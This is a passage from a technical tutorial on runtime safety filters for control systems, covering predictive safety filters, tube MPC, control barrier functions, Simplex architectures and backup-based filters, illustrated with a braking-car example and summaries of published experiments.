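Suppose the plan covers three seconds and must end with the car at rest. A car at 4 m/s needs four seconds to stop, so the controller finds no valid plan at any distance from the wall, even 100 metres.

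A four-second horizon fixes this case, but a car at 6 m/s would need six seconds. The other remedy is a larger terminal set, such as the set *s* ≥ *v*² from the first section, which the car can stay in by braking at half strength. The plan can then end while the car is still moving. The table gives the smallest distance at which each check accepts the car.

| Speed (m/s) | At rest within 3 s | *s* ≥ *v*² now | *s* ≥ *v*² within 3 s | Any safe state |
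|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 m | 4 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 3 | 4.5 m | 9 m | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 4 | never | 16 m | 8.5 m | 8 m |
| 6 | never | 36 m | 22.5 m | 18 m |

At 4 m/s, the terminal set alone requires twice the true minimum distance, but a three-second plan that ends in the set requires only half a metre more than the minimum. A crude safe set can therefore be good enough if the controller can plan a trajectory into it. This is the method's main advantage over computing the largest safe set on a grid. Schoellig and colleagues describe it as shifting the work from computing a set offline to solving an optimisation problem online.

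The controller has to solve this optimization problem at every step, and a longer horizon makes it bigger. If the system is linear, the limits and terminal set have flat sides, and the objective is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that computers can solve quickly. For a nonlinear system, the problem is generally nonconvex, so the solver may return a plan that is only locally best, or fail to find a valid plan when one exists.

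### A tube around the plan

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the system arrives exactly at *x*₁. A disturbance may move it somewhere else, and following the rest of the old plan from there may break a limit.

*Tube-based control* handles this by making a *nominal* plan, which ignores the disturbance, and using a feedback law to steer the true state back towards it. If the feedback can always keep the difference between the two within some fixed set, the true state stays in a tube around the plan. Engineers then tighten the limits on the plan by the width of the tube.

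Consider only the car's speed, which must not exceed 10 m/s. Each second it changes by *u* + *d*, where the disturbance *d* is between −0.2 and 0.2. Let *z* be the planned speed, *c* the planned acceleration and *e* = *v* − *z* the error. If the car simply applied *c*, the error could grow by 0.2 m/s every second and reach 2 m/s after ten. Suppose instead that it corrects half the error each second:

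*u* = *c* − *e*/2, so the next error is *e*/2 + *d*.

If the error is at most 0.4 m/s in either direction, the next error is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The interval from −0.4 to 0.4 is therefore a *robust invariant set* for the error, because no allowed disturbance can push the error out of it. This gives two tightened limits:

- The planned speed must not exceed 9.6 m/s, so that the true speed stays at or below 10.
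- The planned acceleration must stay between −0.8 and 0.8, because the correction may need up to 0.2 of the car's acceleration or braking.

The plan can therefore use only 0.8 m/s² of braking, the same amount that was available under the worst disturbance in the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation. Correcting the whole error each second would narrow the tube to 0.2 m/s without requiring more braking in reserve.

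*Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005) lets the optimiser start the nominal plan away from the true state, provided the true state is inside the tube. If the car is doing 9.9 m/s, above the tightened limit, the plan can start at 9.6. For linear systems, Raković and Mayne report in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* that the online problem with a tube is still a standard quadratic program and only marginally more complex.

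### The smallest safe change to a command

In ordinary model predictive control, the same optimisation handles both the task and safety. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger of ETH Zurich separated them, so that any task controller, including a learned one or a human, can propose the input. Their *predictive safety filter*, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended to nonlinear systems, solves this problem at every step:

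Minimise ‖*u*_task − *u*₀‖ over the inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₙ₋₁, subject to

- *x*₀ = the current state
- *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) for every step of the plan
- every *x*ᵢ within the constraint set and every *u*ᵢ within the input limits
- *x*ₙ in the terminal set.

The filter then applies *u*₀. If the proposed command can start a safe plan, the minimum is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest input that can start one. The objective does not include the rest of the plan, which serves only to prove that an escape exists.

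Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall at 3 m/s, the task controller asks for full throttle, and every plan has to end at rest. The filter's response depends on the horizon:

| Horizon (s) | Input the filter applies |
|---|---|
| 3 | −1 (full braking) |
| 4 | 0 (coasting) |
| 5 | 0.125 (gentle acceleration) |

With a three-second horizon, the car has to start braking immediately to stop within that time. With five seconds, it can speed up to 3.125 m/s and still stop just short of the wall. A much longer horizon would hardly help, because the car is now limited by distance rather than time. A short horizon makes the filter more intrusive, even though all three versions are safe.

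To allow for errors in the model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits more at each successive step of the plan, because small errors accumulate. They prove that for any such tightening there is some size of model error the filter can tolerate. If the error stays below that size with a chosen probability, and a plan exists at the start, the system stays within its limits at all times with at least that probability. If the model comes from data, the filter also restricts its plans to regions where the model is accurate enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) presents a version for neural-network models.

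They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to standing upright, at 180, without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. The filter planned 20 steps ahead, tightening the limits by 2 per cent at the first step and by about 38 per cent at the last. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of practice, the pendulum reached the upright position without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning controller broke the limits.

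### When the solver finds no plan

In the pendulum test, the terminal set contained the states in which the pendulum was within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and moving at no more than 30 degrees per second. The terminal controller applied no torque. A pendulum that is at 30 degrees and still moving outwards leaves this set, although it stays within the wider limits. The last step of the shifted plan may therefore end outside the terminal set, so recursive feasibility can fail.

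Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm covers this case. If the solver finds no plan of full length, the filter:

1. looks for a plan that is shorter by the number of steps since the last success
2. switches to the terminal controller when no steps are left.

If the model is exact, the remainder of the last successful plan always provides a shorter plan. The system is in the terminal set by the time that plan runs out. The filter therefore keeps its guarantee even if several searches in a row fail.

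This doesn't help if an unexpected disturbance pushes the system to a state from which no valid plan exists. The old plan no longer starts at the true state and the optimisation has no solution, so the filter can't issue a command.

A common remedy is to use *soft constraints*, which let the plan exceed a limit but add a penalty for doing so. Each predicted state gets a *slack*, the amount by which it may exceed the limit, and the optimiser minimises the total slack. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty gives the same answer as hard limits whenever a plan within those limits exists. When no such plan exists, the filter still gets a plan, but nothing yet ensures that following it will bring the system back to a state where the limits can be met.

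The shifted-plan argument shows what is missing. Suppose the best plan stays within the limits now but exceeds one by 0.2 ten steps ahead. After one step, the shifted plan exceeds it by 0.2 nine steps ahead, so the total slack has not fallen. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, make two changes to ensure that it does:

- **Tighter limits later in the plan.** In one example, a limit of 1 shrinks by 0.005 with each step. A state of 1.2 planned ten steps ahead exceeds its limit of 0.95 by 0.25. One step later, the same state is nine steps ahead, its limit is 0.955, and the excess is 0.245.
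- **A penalty for ending outside the terminal set.** It uses a function that some input can always reduce when the state is outside the set but not too far away. Adding one more step to the plan therefore reduces this penalty too.

The filter first finds the smallest total penalty, then holds those slacks fixed and chooses the input closest to the proposed command. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if the terminal penalty has enough weight, the total falls towards zero from any state in a known region around the safe set, provided no further disturbance occurs. They call the total penalty a *predictive barrier function* because it is a control barrier function.

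In simulation, a car started outside its limits, which were 2 metres from the centre line and 45 degrees from the road's direction. Using plans of 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, it returned in every run shown from the extreme points of the recovery region. However, the theorem gives no deadline for the return, and the system may keep breaking its limits on the way back. That may be acceptable if the car has drifted over a lane marking, but the guarantee doesn't help if it has already hit a wall.

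Recovery also takes more computation, because the filter has to solve two optimisation problems at each step. For a model of a miniature racing car, *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) reports that solving both took 500 milliseconds on average, but the car needed a new command every 20 milliseconds. The paper therefore trains a neural network to approximate the barrier function.

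### A miniature racing car

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, tested the filter on a real 1:28-scale car. The track was 80 centimetres wide, cameras measured the car's position, and a laptop sent it commands by radio. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned only 0.75 seconds (60 steps) ahead.

Computing power limited the horizon, so the team worked on enlarging the terminal set. Their set contains states in which the car is near the centre line and close to a chosen speed, so the plan doesn't have to end with a stop. They designed one steering and throttle law to keep the car in this set on bends of 21 different curvatures. They then searched for counterexamples from 1,000 random starting points and found none.

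In one experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick. The filter barely changed the commands while the driving was sensible. When the driver deliberately failed to steer round corners or swerved towards the wall, the filter changed both steering and throttle and kept the car on the track.

In another experiment, a neural network learned to race on the physical car by imitating an expert controller. The network drove, the expert labelled each state the network had visited with the right action, and the network retrained on the larger set of examples. In the first round the network tried to cut across the track's corners, and the filter intervened repeatedly. A few rounds later it drove much more consistently, with almost no major interventions. The filter let the network make its early mistakes on real hardware without the car leaving the track.

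These experiments show that a laptop can run the filter fast enough for aggressive driving, but the guarantee did not strictly apply. The team made the track limits and the terminal set soft so that the optimization would always have a solution. They also designed the terminal set for bends of constant curvature, and the proof does not cover changes in curvature. Tearle and colleagues judged this adequate in practice because the conservative design left enough margin to absorb those changes.

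### Making the system settle

A predictive safety filter would let a task controller drive the car back and forth in front of the wall forever. Some applications also need stability, for example to keep a car close to a planned path. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds one constraint to provide it.

They give every plan a cost that grows with its distance from the target, and the filter accepts only plans whose cost is below a bound. After each step, the new bound is

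the cost of the last plan − *ζ* × the cost of the step just taken,

where *ζ* is between a small positive number and 1. With a suitable terminal cost, the shifted plan always meets this bound, so recursive feasibility still holds. Because the bound keeps falling, the system has to converge to its target. A small *ζ* makes it fall slowly and leaves the task controller more freedom.

In a simulated double lane change, the filter set *ζ* itself, with a minimum of 0.1. For the first five seconds, it could pass the driver's commands unchanged, including some very harsh steering. After that, the commands would have made the car unstable, so the filter lowered *ζ* to its minimum and intervened to keep the car near its path. The guarantee assumes an exact model, though Milios and colleagues note that engineers could add a tube to handle disturbances.

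### Policies that propose several manoeuvres

The standard filter chooses the safe input closest to one proposed command, but a learned controller may offer several distinct options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. If its preferred option is unsafe, the closest safe input may be to stop, even though another option is safe.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) treats the options as a weighted mixture of probability distributions over whole trajectories. Its filter looks for the trajectory within the limits that is most probable under the mixture, so the optimiser can move to another option without a separate switching rule.

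The researchers simulated 100 parking attempts in a lot with four possible spaces. In half of them, a wall blocked the side that the learned controller initially preferred. They compared their filter with one that followed only the preferred option and one that filtered all four options separately and picked the best result. The table shows how many attempts out of 50 reached a space.

| Layout | Horizon (s) | Favourite only | Four separate filters | Jun and Joa |
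|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Blocked | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open | 2 | 50 | 17 | 49 |

The new filter was much better at finishing the task, except in the open layout with the longer horizon, where following the favourite worked just as well. It also took about 80 milliseconds per step with the two-second horizon, compared with 237 to 351 for the four separate filters.

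None of the filters caused a collision, but this is weak evidence of safety. Jun and Joa's plans don't have to end in a terminal set, and they acknowledge that their method does not guarantee recursive feasibility. Their simulated car can also stop from 3 m/s in a single 0.1-second step. A car that stops this quickly has hardly any states from which a collision is unavoidable, so the test could not reveal the failure that terminal sets prevent.

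## Control barrier functions: a condition checked at one state

A predictive filter has to find a complete plan at every step. A *control barrier function* replaces the plan with an inequality that involves only the current state and the proposed command. The runtime check therefore needs much less computation, but an engineer first has to find a suitable function and prove that it works.

### How fast the margin may shrink

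Let *h*(*x*) be a smooth function that is at least zero on a proposed safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call *h* a control barrier function if, at every state in the region considered, some admissible input *u* satisfies

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

Here *ḣ* is the rate of change of *h*, and *α* is a strictly increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. Engineers often choose *α*(*h*) = *γh*, where *γ* is a positive constant.

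With *γ* = 1, a margin of 3.5 metres can shrink at no more than 3.5 metres per second, and this limit falls as the margin does. At least 1.29 metres remain after one second and 0.17 metres after three. The margin can approach zero but never reach it, so a controller that always satisfies the condition keeps the system in the set. The theorem also requires the controller to be locally Lipschitz and the slope of *h* to be non-zero on the boundary. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) removes the slope requirement with an argument that covers the whole region instead of just the boundary.

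On the boundary, *h* = 0 and the condition becomes *ḣ* ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition. Nagumo's theorem places no restriction on the system inside the set, so a filter based on it alone could do nothing until the last moment and then brake fully. Some earlier barrier methods instead required *ḣ* ≥ 0 throughout the set, so the car would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards the wall, even from 100 metres away. The term −*α*(*h*) lets the margin fall quickly when it is large and slowly when it is small.

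Ames and colleagues also give a converse. If some controller keeps the system in a closed, bounded set described by a suitable *h*, then *h* satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some *α*. For such sets, the condition is therefore no stricter than safety requires.

### Changing the command as little as possible

In many machines the input enters the dynamics linearly, so that *x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. At a known state, the barrier condition is then linear in *u*. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) uses this to turn the filter into a quadratic program:

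Minimise ‖*u* − *u*_task‖² over the admissible inputs *u*, subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

For the car moving towards the wall, take *h* = *s* − *v*²/2. Its rate of change is −*v*(1 + *u*), so with *α*(*h*) = *γh* the condition is

*u* ≤ *γh*/*v* − 1.

At 8 metres and 3 m/s, *h* is 3.5. With *γ* = 1 the car may accelerate at up to 0.17 m/s², so the filter reduces a full-throttle command from the task controller to that value. At the same distance and 4 m/s, *h* is zero and the car must brake fully. The table gives the highest acceleration the filter allows at 8 metres.

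| Speed (m/s) | Margin *h* (m) | *γ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | −0.42 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1.9 | −0.73 | −0.46 | 1 |
| 3.9 | 0.4 | −0.95 | −0.90 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A small *γ* makes the car brake early and gently, while a large one leaves the task controller's commands unchanged until the car is almost at the boundary. All three values are safe here because full braking holds *h* constant, which satisfies the condition for any *γ*.

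If a disturbance can change the acceleration by up to 0.2, the engineer can use *h* = *s* − *v*²/1.6 and require the condition to hold for the worst disturbance. With *γ* = 1, the acceleration limit at 8 metres and 3 m/s falls from 0.17 to −0.37, so the car has to brake.

The condition can also bring a system back into the set after a small error. Outside the set *h* is negative, so the inequality requires it to rise. Suppose the engineer uses the smaller set *s* ≥ *v*², with *h* = *s* − *v*². A car at 8 metres and 3 m/s is just outside this set, and the filter makes it brake at 0.67 m/s² or harder, which increases *h*. With the true parabola as the boundary, recovery is impossible because a car outside it can no longer stop in time. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays in a somewhat larger set than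 the intended one. Leaving some space between the chosen set and failure is therefore sensible.

### Why distance alone does not work

The car's only limit is *s* ≥ 0, but *h* = *s* does not work as a barrier function because the resulting condition does not contain the input. The rate of change of distance is −*v*, so with *α*(*h*) = *h* the condition is *v* ≤ *s*. At 8 metres and 8 m/s, the filter would accept any command, including full throttle, even though the car needs 32 metres to stop.

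In *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, Xiao and Belta (2019) find the same problem for a car that must keep a fixed gap behind another. The *relative degree* of *h* is the number of times one must differentiate *h* before the input appears. Distance has relative degree two, because the input changes speed and speed changes distance. The function *s* − *v*²/2 already contains speed, so one differentiation is enough while the car is moving.

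Xiao and Belta's *higher-order* barrier functions apply the condition repeatedly until the input appears. For the car, with both *α* functions equal to multiplication by a constant *k*:

1. Start with *h* = *s*.
2. Define *ψ* = *ḣ* + *kh* = *ks* − *v*.
3. Require *ψ̇* ≥ −*kψ*, which gives *u* ≤ *k*²*s* − 2*kv*.

If *ψ* stays non-negative, so does *h*, but this is guaranteed only if both functions start non-negative. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes the same restriction for the general construction. Ames and colleagues describe a version with linear *α* functions, called exponential barrier functions, and report simulations in which the two-legged robot DURUS walks over stepping stones. Two barriers keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so it lands on the next stone.

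The higher-order condition contains the input, but it may require more braking than the car can deliver. With *k* = 1, a car at 8 metres and 8 m/s would have to brake at 8 m/s². At 8 metres and 4.5 m/s, the condition requires exactly 1 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, so the filter finds a solution. However, the car needs 10.1 metres to stop, and a moment later no admissible input satisfies the condition. As with a plan that has no terminal set, finding a solution at one state does not guarantee that there will be one later.

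A smaller *k* and a speed limit can fix this. Inside the set where *v* ≤ *ks*, the condition never requires braking harder than *kv*, so with *k* = 0.25 and a top speed of 4 m/s, the brakes are always sufficient. However, the car is then limited to 2 m/s at 8 metres, half the true safe speed.

Some systems need a different construction. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the input loses its influence at certain states, so no function that keeps the output within the desired margin can meet the higher-order definition.

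### Using the value function as a barrier

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can supply a barrier function without guesswork. In the largest safe set, the best controller can always stop the safety value function *V* from falling, which is more than the barrier condition requires. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that a smooth *V* is therefore a valid barrier function for every *α*. The car's function *s* − *v*²/2 is its value function when there is no disturbance.

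Choi and colleagues include the permitted rate of approach in the value function itself. Their *control barrier-value function* is the smallest value of e^(*γt*)*g*(*x*(*t*)) over the run, where *g* is the present safety margin, when the controller acts to maximize that value and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The exponential factor is always positive, so it does not change the sign of the margin, and the safe set stays the same. But it gives later margins more weight, so the optimal controller may let the margin shrink at a limited rate. In a double-integrator simulation, the controller reached its target with *γ* = 0.5 but not with 0.2 or 0. The resulting quadratic program has a solution wherever the value function is differentiable, even with bounded inputs and disturbances.

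Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, extend the barrier condition to functions with kinks by applying it in the viscosity sense introduced earlier. They prove that a continuous function can guarantee a limited rate of approach to the boundary exactly when it passes this test. If two functions pass with the same *α*, taking the larger value at each state gives a function that also passes, so engineers can combine two safe sets. Engineers would take the smaller value to enforce two constraints at once, but this is not always safe because the constraints may require opposite inputs.

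Reachability can also repair an engineer's guessed barrier. In *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Tonkens and Herbert (2022) start the backward calculation from the guessed function instead of the present safety margin. Each round can add safe states but not unsafe ones. When the calculation converges, the result is a valid safe set.

For the car, suppose the guess is *s* − *v*². At 4 m/s, calculating backward for three seconds reduces the required distance from 16 metres to 8.5, the same result as a three-second plan with *s* ≥ *v*² as its terminal set. Calculating backward for four seconds reduces it to the true minimum.

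In a cruise-control simulation, Tonkens and Herbert started from a valid barrier that ignored friction. The refined function accounted for friction, which helps a car brake, so the car could hold its target speed of 24 m/s for longer. If the initial guess contains unsafe states, an unfinished calculation guarantees safety only up to the time horizon it has reached. Because the method computes on a grid, it is practical only for systems with up to about six state variables.

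### What the simpler runtime check costs

| | Grid value function | Predictive filter | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in advance | Solve a game on a grid, with cost exponential in the number of variables | Find a terminal set, which can be small | Find *h* and prove it valid; no general method |
| Work at each step | Look up the value and its slope | Optimise a whole plan | Optimise one input |
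| Safe set | The largest, apart from grid error | States that can reach the terminal set within the horizon | States with *h* ≥ 0, often fewer than the largest set |

Barrier functions are most attractive when a machine has many variables but a structure simple enough to derive *h* by hand. Engineers can also construct *h* from a fallback manoeuvre or train a neural network to approximate it. Unlike a predictive filter, a barrier filter cannot compensate for a crude safe set by planning a path into it.

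### Candidates that nobody has proved valid

*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) lists finding a valid barrier among the field's major challenges, and says that input limits and high relative degree make it harder. Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that many published demonstrations use only a *candidate*, a function whose non-negative set contains no failures, and apply the theorem without checking that an admissible input always exists. The guarantee is then only that the system is safe if some controller can keep it safe.

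A candidate barrier can be invalid even when the input appears in its condition. For cruise control on a small wheeled robot called a Khepera, Ames and colleagues use the barrier *h* = *D* − *τv*, where *D* is the gap ahead and *τ* is the minimum time between vehicles. Applied to the car with *τ* = 2, this is the two-second rule from the first section. On the barrier's boundary, the condition requires braking at *v*/2, which exceeds the car's limit at any speed above 2 m/s. At 6 metres and 3 m/s, the car leaves the set even under full braking, although it could still stop before the wall.

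Kim also argues that many demonstrations use models that are too easy. A *single integrator* is a model whose input sets velocity directly, so it can stop instantly. In 100 simulated trials among ten fixed obstacles, such a robot never collided, either with a barrier or with a naive rule that only checked its next position. A double integrator with acceleration limited to 5 m/s² collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials under a similar naive rule. With a higher-order barrier, the collision rate depended on the constant *k* and the top speed:

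| *k* | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 82% | 74% |

The collisions prove that those settings are invalid, but Kim points out that a lack of collisions does not prove the other settings valid. Even a single integrator can fail when obstacles move. In another simulation with 20 moving obstacles, adding a barrier filter to a learned controller cut collisions from 19.4 to 10.8 per cent of 500 runs, whereas a valid guarantee would imply none.

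Several groups have tried to account for input limits when constructing barrier functions. In *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, Agrawal and Panagou (2021) shrink the set defined by a candidate function until the available inputs can keep the state inside it. They consider a system with *x*′ = *x* + *u*, where *u* is between −1 and 1 and *x* must not exceed 2. At *x* = 2, even the strongest correction, *u* = −1, leaves *x* rising at 1 per second, so *h* = 2 − *x* is not a valid barrier.

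The method defines a new function, the smallest value of *ḣ* + *α*(*h*) over all admissible inputs. With *α*(*h*) = 2*h*, this function is 3 − 3*x*, which is non-negative when *x* ≤ 1. At *x* = 1 the input −1 holds the system still, so this smaller set is safe, and here it is also the largest safe set. With *α*(*h*) = 3*h*, the method gives *x* ≤ 1.25, which is still too large, so the method has to be applied again.

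Agrawal and Panagou prove that the final set is safe if, at every state in it, some admissible input satisfies the last condition. They apply the method to simulated cruise control and spacecraft rendezvous. *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints* (2024) instead searches for the largest inner set that respects the input limits. When the dynamics and constraints are polynomials, *sum-of-squares programming* can prove a barrier valid by writing certain expressions as sums of squares, which are never negative. Ames and colleagues cite its use for combined lane keeping and cruise control.

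These methods answer Kim's objection for systems where engineers can complete the proof. But Agrawal and Panagou note that sum-of-squares programming, like grid methods, scales poorly, and their own method still requires someone to check the last condition across the whole set. The quadratic program may be quick to solve even for a machine with dozens of variables, but this is not evidence that its barrier is valid.

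## Checking a learned controller at runtime

A value function, a predictive plan and a barrier condition can each serve as a filter on a controller that nobody has proved safe. These filters test commands in different ways, but Hsu and colleagues show that all such filters have the same three parts and that one proof covers them.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention rule

The *monitor* tests whether a proposed command is safe. The *fallback controller* waits in reserve and only has to keep the system safe. The *intervention rule* determines what the machine does when a command fails the test. The filters from earlier sections fit this pattern:

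| Filter | What the monitor tests | Fallback | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid value function | Is the worst value after the next step at least zero? | The input that makes that value largest | Switch to the fallback |
| Predictive filter | Can a safe plan start with this command? | The rest of the last valid plan | Apply the closest command that passes |
| Control barrier function | Does the command satisfy the barrier condition? | The input that raises *h* fastest | Apply the closest command that passes |

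A barrier filter has no separate fallback program. The input that satisfies its condition at each state serves as the fallback.

### The Simplex architecture

Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. An early version is Simplex, a software architecture that Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. In Simplex, an unverified *advanced controller* normally runs the machine, a simpler *baseline controller* stands by, and a *decision module* switches between them. Engineers certify only the baseline controller and the decision module in advance.

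*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) traces the Simplex design to *analytic redundancy*, the use of two controllers with the same interfaces but different implementations. The implementations differ because a bug in one program could make two copies of it fail together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design covers only faults in the advanced controller, so the guarantee no longer holds if the decision module or the fallback does not run correctly.

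Certifying the fallback in advance is also hard if it is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance certification with a check at runtime. If the fallback's plan fails the check, the machine continues with the last plan that passed, as a self-driving car with online verification does. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

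A machine may need several monitors and fallbacks. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of the area where it may fly. With separate fallbacks, the decision module can deal with the ground first, but the aircraft may cross the geofence while it climbs. A single fallback designed for both hazards may find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. The fallback must also not cause other harm. If two robots are physically connected, for example, a sudden escape manoeuvre could damage them, so engineers may add an *interlock* monitor that blocks it.

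### Why the filter keeps the system safe

Hsu and colleagues require that a command pass the monitor only if the present state is within its limits and the fallback can keep the system safe after the next step, under any disturbance. They also require the filter to apply only commands that pass, whenever the fallback's own command passes.

Their theorem says that if the fallback passes at the start, the system stays safe for ever, whatever the task controller does. The proof goes one step at a time:

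1. The fallback passes at the start, so there is at least one command that passes, and the filter applies such a command.
2. Because that command passed, the present state is within its limits and the fallback can keep the system safe from the next state.
3. The fallback is therefore still available at the next state, and the filter again applies a command that leaves it available.
4. The same argument applies at every later step.

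The task controller can be a neural network, a person or a random number generator, because the proof does not depend on how the controller chooses commands. The filter only has to keep the fallback usable, even if the fallback never runs.

Under these definitions, a monitor may be too strict and reject a safe fallback. In step 3, the filter must then apply the fallback anyway, which is safe because the previous check covered it. The guarantee would fail if the filter let the task controller's command through instead. Checks that simulate the fallback until it reaches a terminal set avoid this problem, because the rest of an approved manoeuvre passes again at the next step.

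The theorem also covers a robot exploring a building without a map. The robot treats space as free only after its sensors have confirmed that it is, and its fallback is to brake. The filter rejects any command after which the robot could not stop within the known free space. If nothing in the building moves, new observations can only enlarge that space, so a stop that was possible before remains possible.

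### Three algorithms that share a fallback

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three algorithms that start from a given fallback controller and terminal set.

**Model predictive shielding** makes one yes-or-no decision per control period:

1. Simulate the task controller for one control period.
2. From the predicted state, simulate the fallback for a fixed time.
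3. If the whole trajectory stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set, let the task controller run for this period. Otherwise, run the fallback.

**gatekeeper** looks for the longest time that the task controller can safely run:

1. Simulate the task controller up to a maximum time, followed by the fallback.
2. If the trajectory fails, shorten the task controller's part and try again.
3. Let the task controller run for the longest time that passes. If no such time exists, run the fallback.

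**Backup barrier functions** use the fallback to define a safe set but never switch to it:

1. Simulate the fallback from the present state.
2. At points along that trajectory, calculate how the present command would change the margin to the limits.
3. Apply the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier condition at all those points and at the terminal set.

The predictive safety filter differs from all three because it searches for a new escape plan instead of simulating a given fallback.

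Model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time. If gatekeeper's search includes that time, it accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts. Trying more times helps when the fallback is poor. Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall at 3.5 m/s, the task controller is already braking fully, and the fallback brakes at half strength. The fallback needs 12.25 metres to stop, so model predictive shielding rejects the task controller and switches to the fallback, which hits the wall at about 2 m/s. The theorem does not apply here because the fallback did not pass the check at the start. After 1.6 seconds of full braking, however, the car would be 3.68 metres from the wall at 1.9 m/s, and the fallback would need only 3.61 metres to stop. Because gatekeeper checks this later switching time, it lets the task controller continue.

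For those 1.6 seconds, however, the fallback could not save the car, so the car's safety depends on the task controller doing what the simulation predicted. Model predictive shielding requires predicting the task controller for only one control period, which is an advantage if a learned controller reacts unpredictably to new sensor readings.

### Results in a hallway and on a highway

Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a pocket at the side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The task controller drove the robot towards the goal, and the fallback controller drove it to the pocket and kept it there.

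In the highway test, a simulated car followed a clear lane on a five-lane road. The fallback moved the car to an empty lane farther over, across a lane with a moving obstacle. The table shows how much of the time each filter left the task controller's command unchanged.

| Test | Filter | Task controller left alone | Reached goal | Average computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 |
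| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 |
| Highway | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.9 |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.6 |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.6 |

In the hallway, the two unsuccessful filters sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached. During the first pass, gatekeeper hid the robot, then let it leave once it found a later time when switching to the fallback would work. On the highway, the other two filters changed lanes needlessly because their test for safety was whether the car could carry out the lane change. Testing gatekeeper's switching times in parallel cut its computing time in the hallway to 1.3 milliseconds without changing the robot's behaviour.

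These are averages over only five simulated trials per test, and one of the paper's authors, Dimitra Panagou, also helped to develop gatekeeper. The hallway test also favours a long search. In that test, gatekeeper could consider trajectories of up to 22 seconds, which helps only if it can predict the obstacle's motion for that long. With a short search or widely spaced switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. All three filters become more restrictive if the fallback is poor.

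### The check must cover the next control period

Any filter that tests only the present state, including the Hamilton-Jacobi filter, can act too late. At 8 metres and 3.7 m/s the car is safe, but if it coasts for half a second, it has 6.15 metres left and needs 6.85 to stop.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes the standard remedy, which is to check what happens if the advanced controller runs for one control interval and the fallback runs from then on. The table gives the smallest distance at which the car, moving at 3.7 m/s, can safely begin each command.

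| Control period (s) | Full braking | Coasting | Full throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8 m | 7.2 m | 7.6 m |
| 0.5 | 6.8 m | 8.7 m | 10.8 m |
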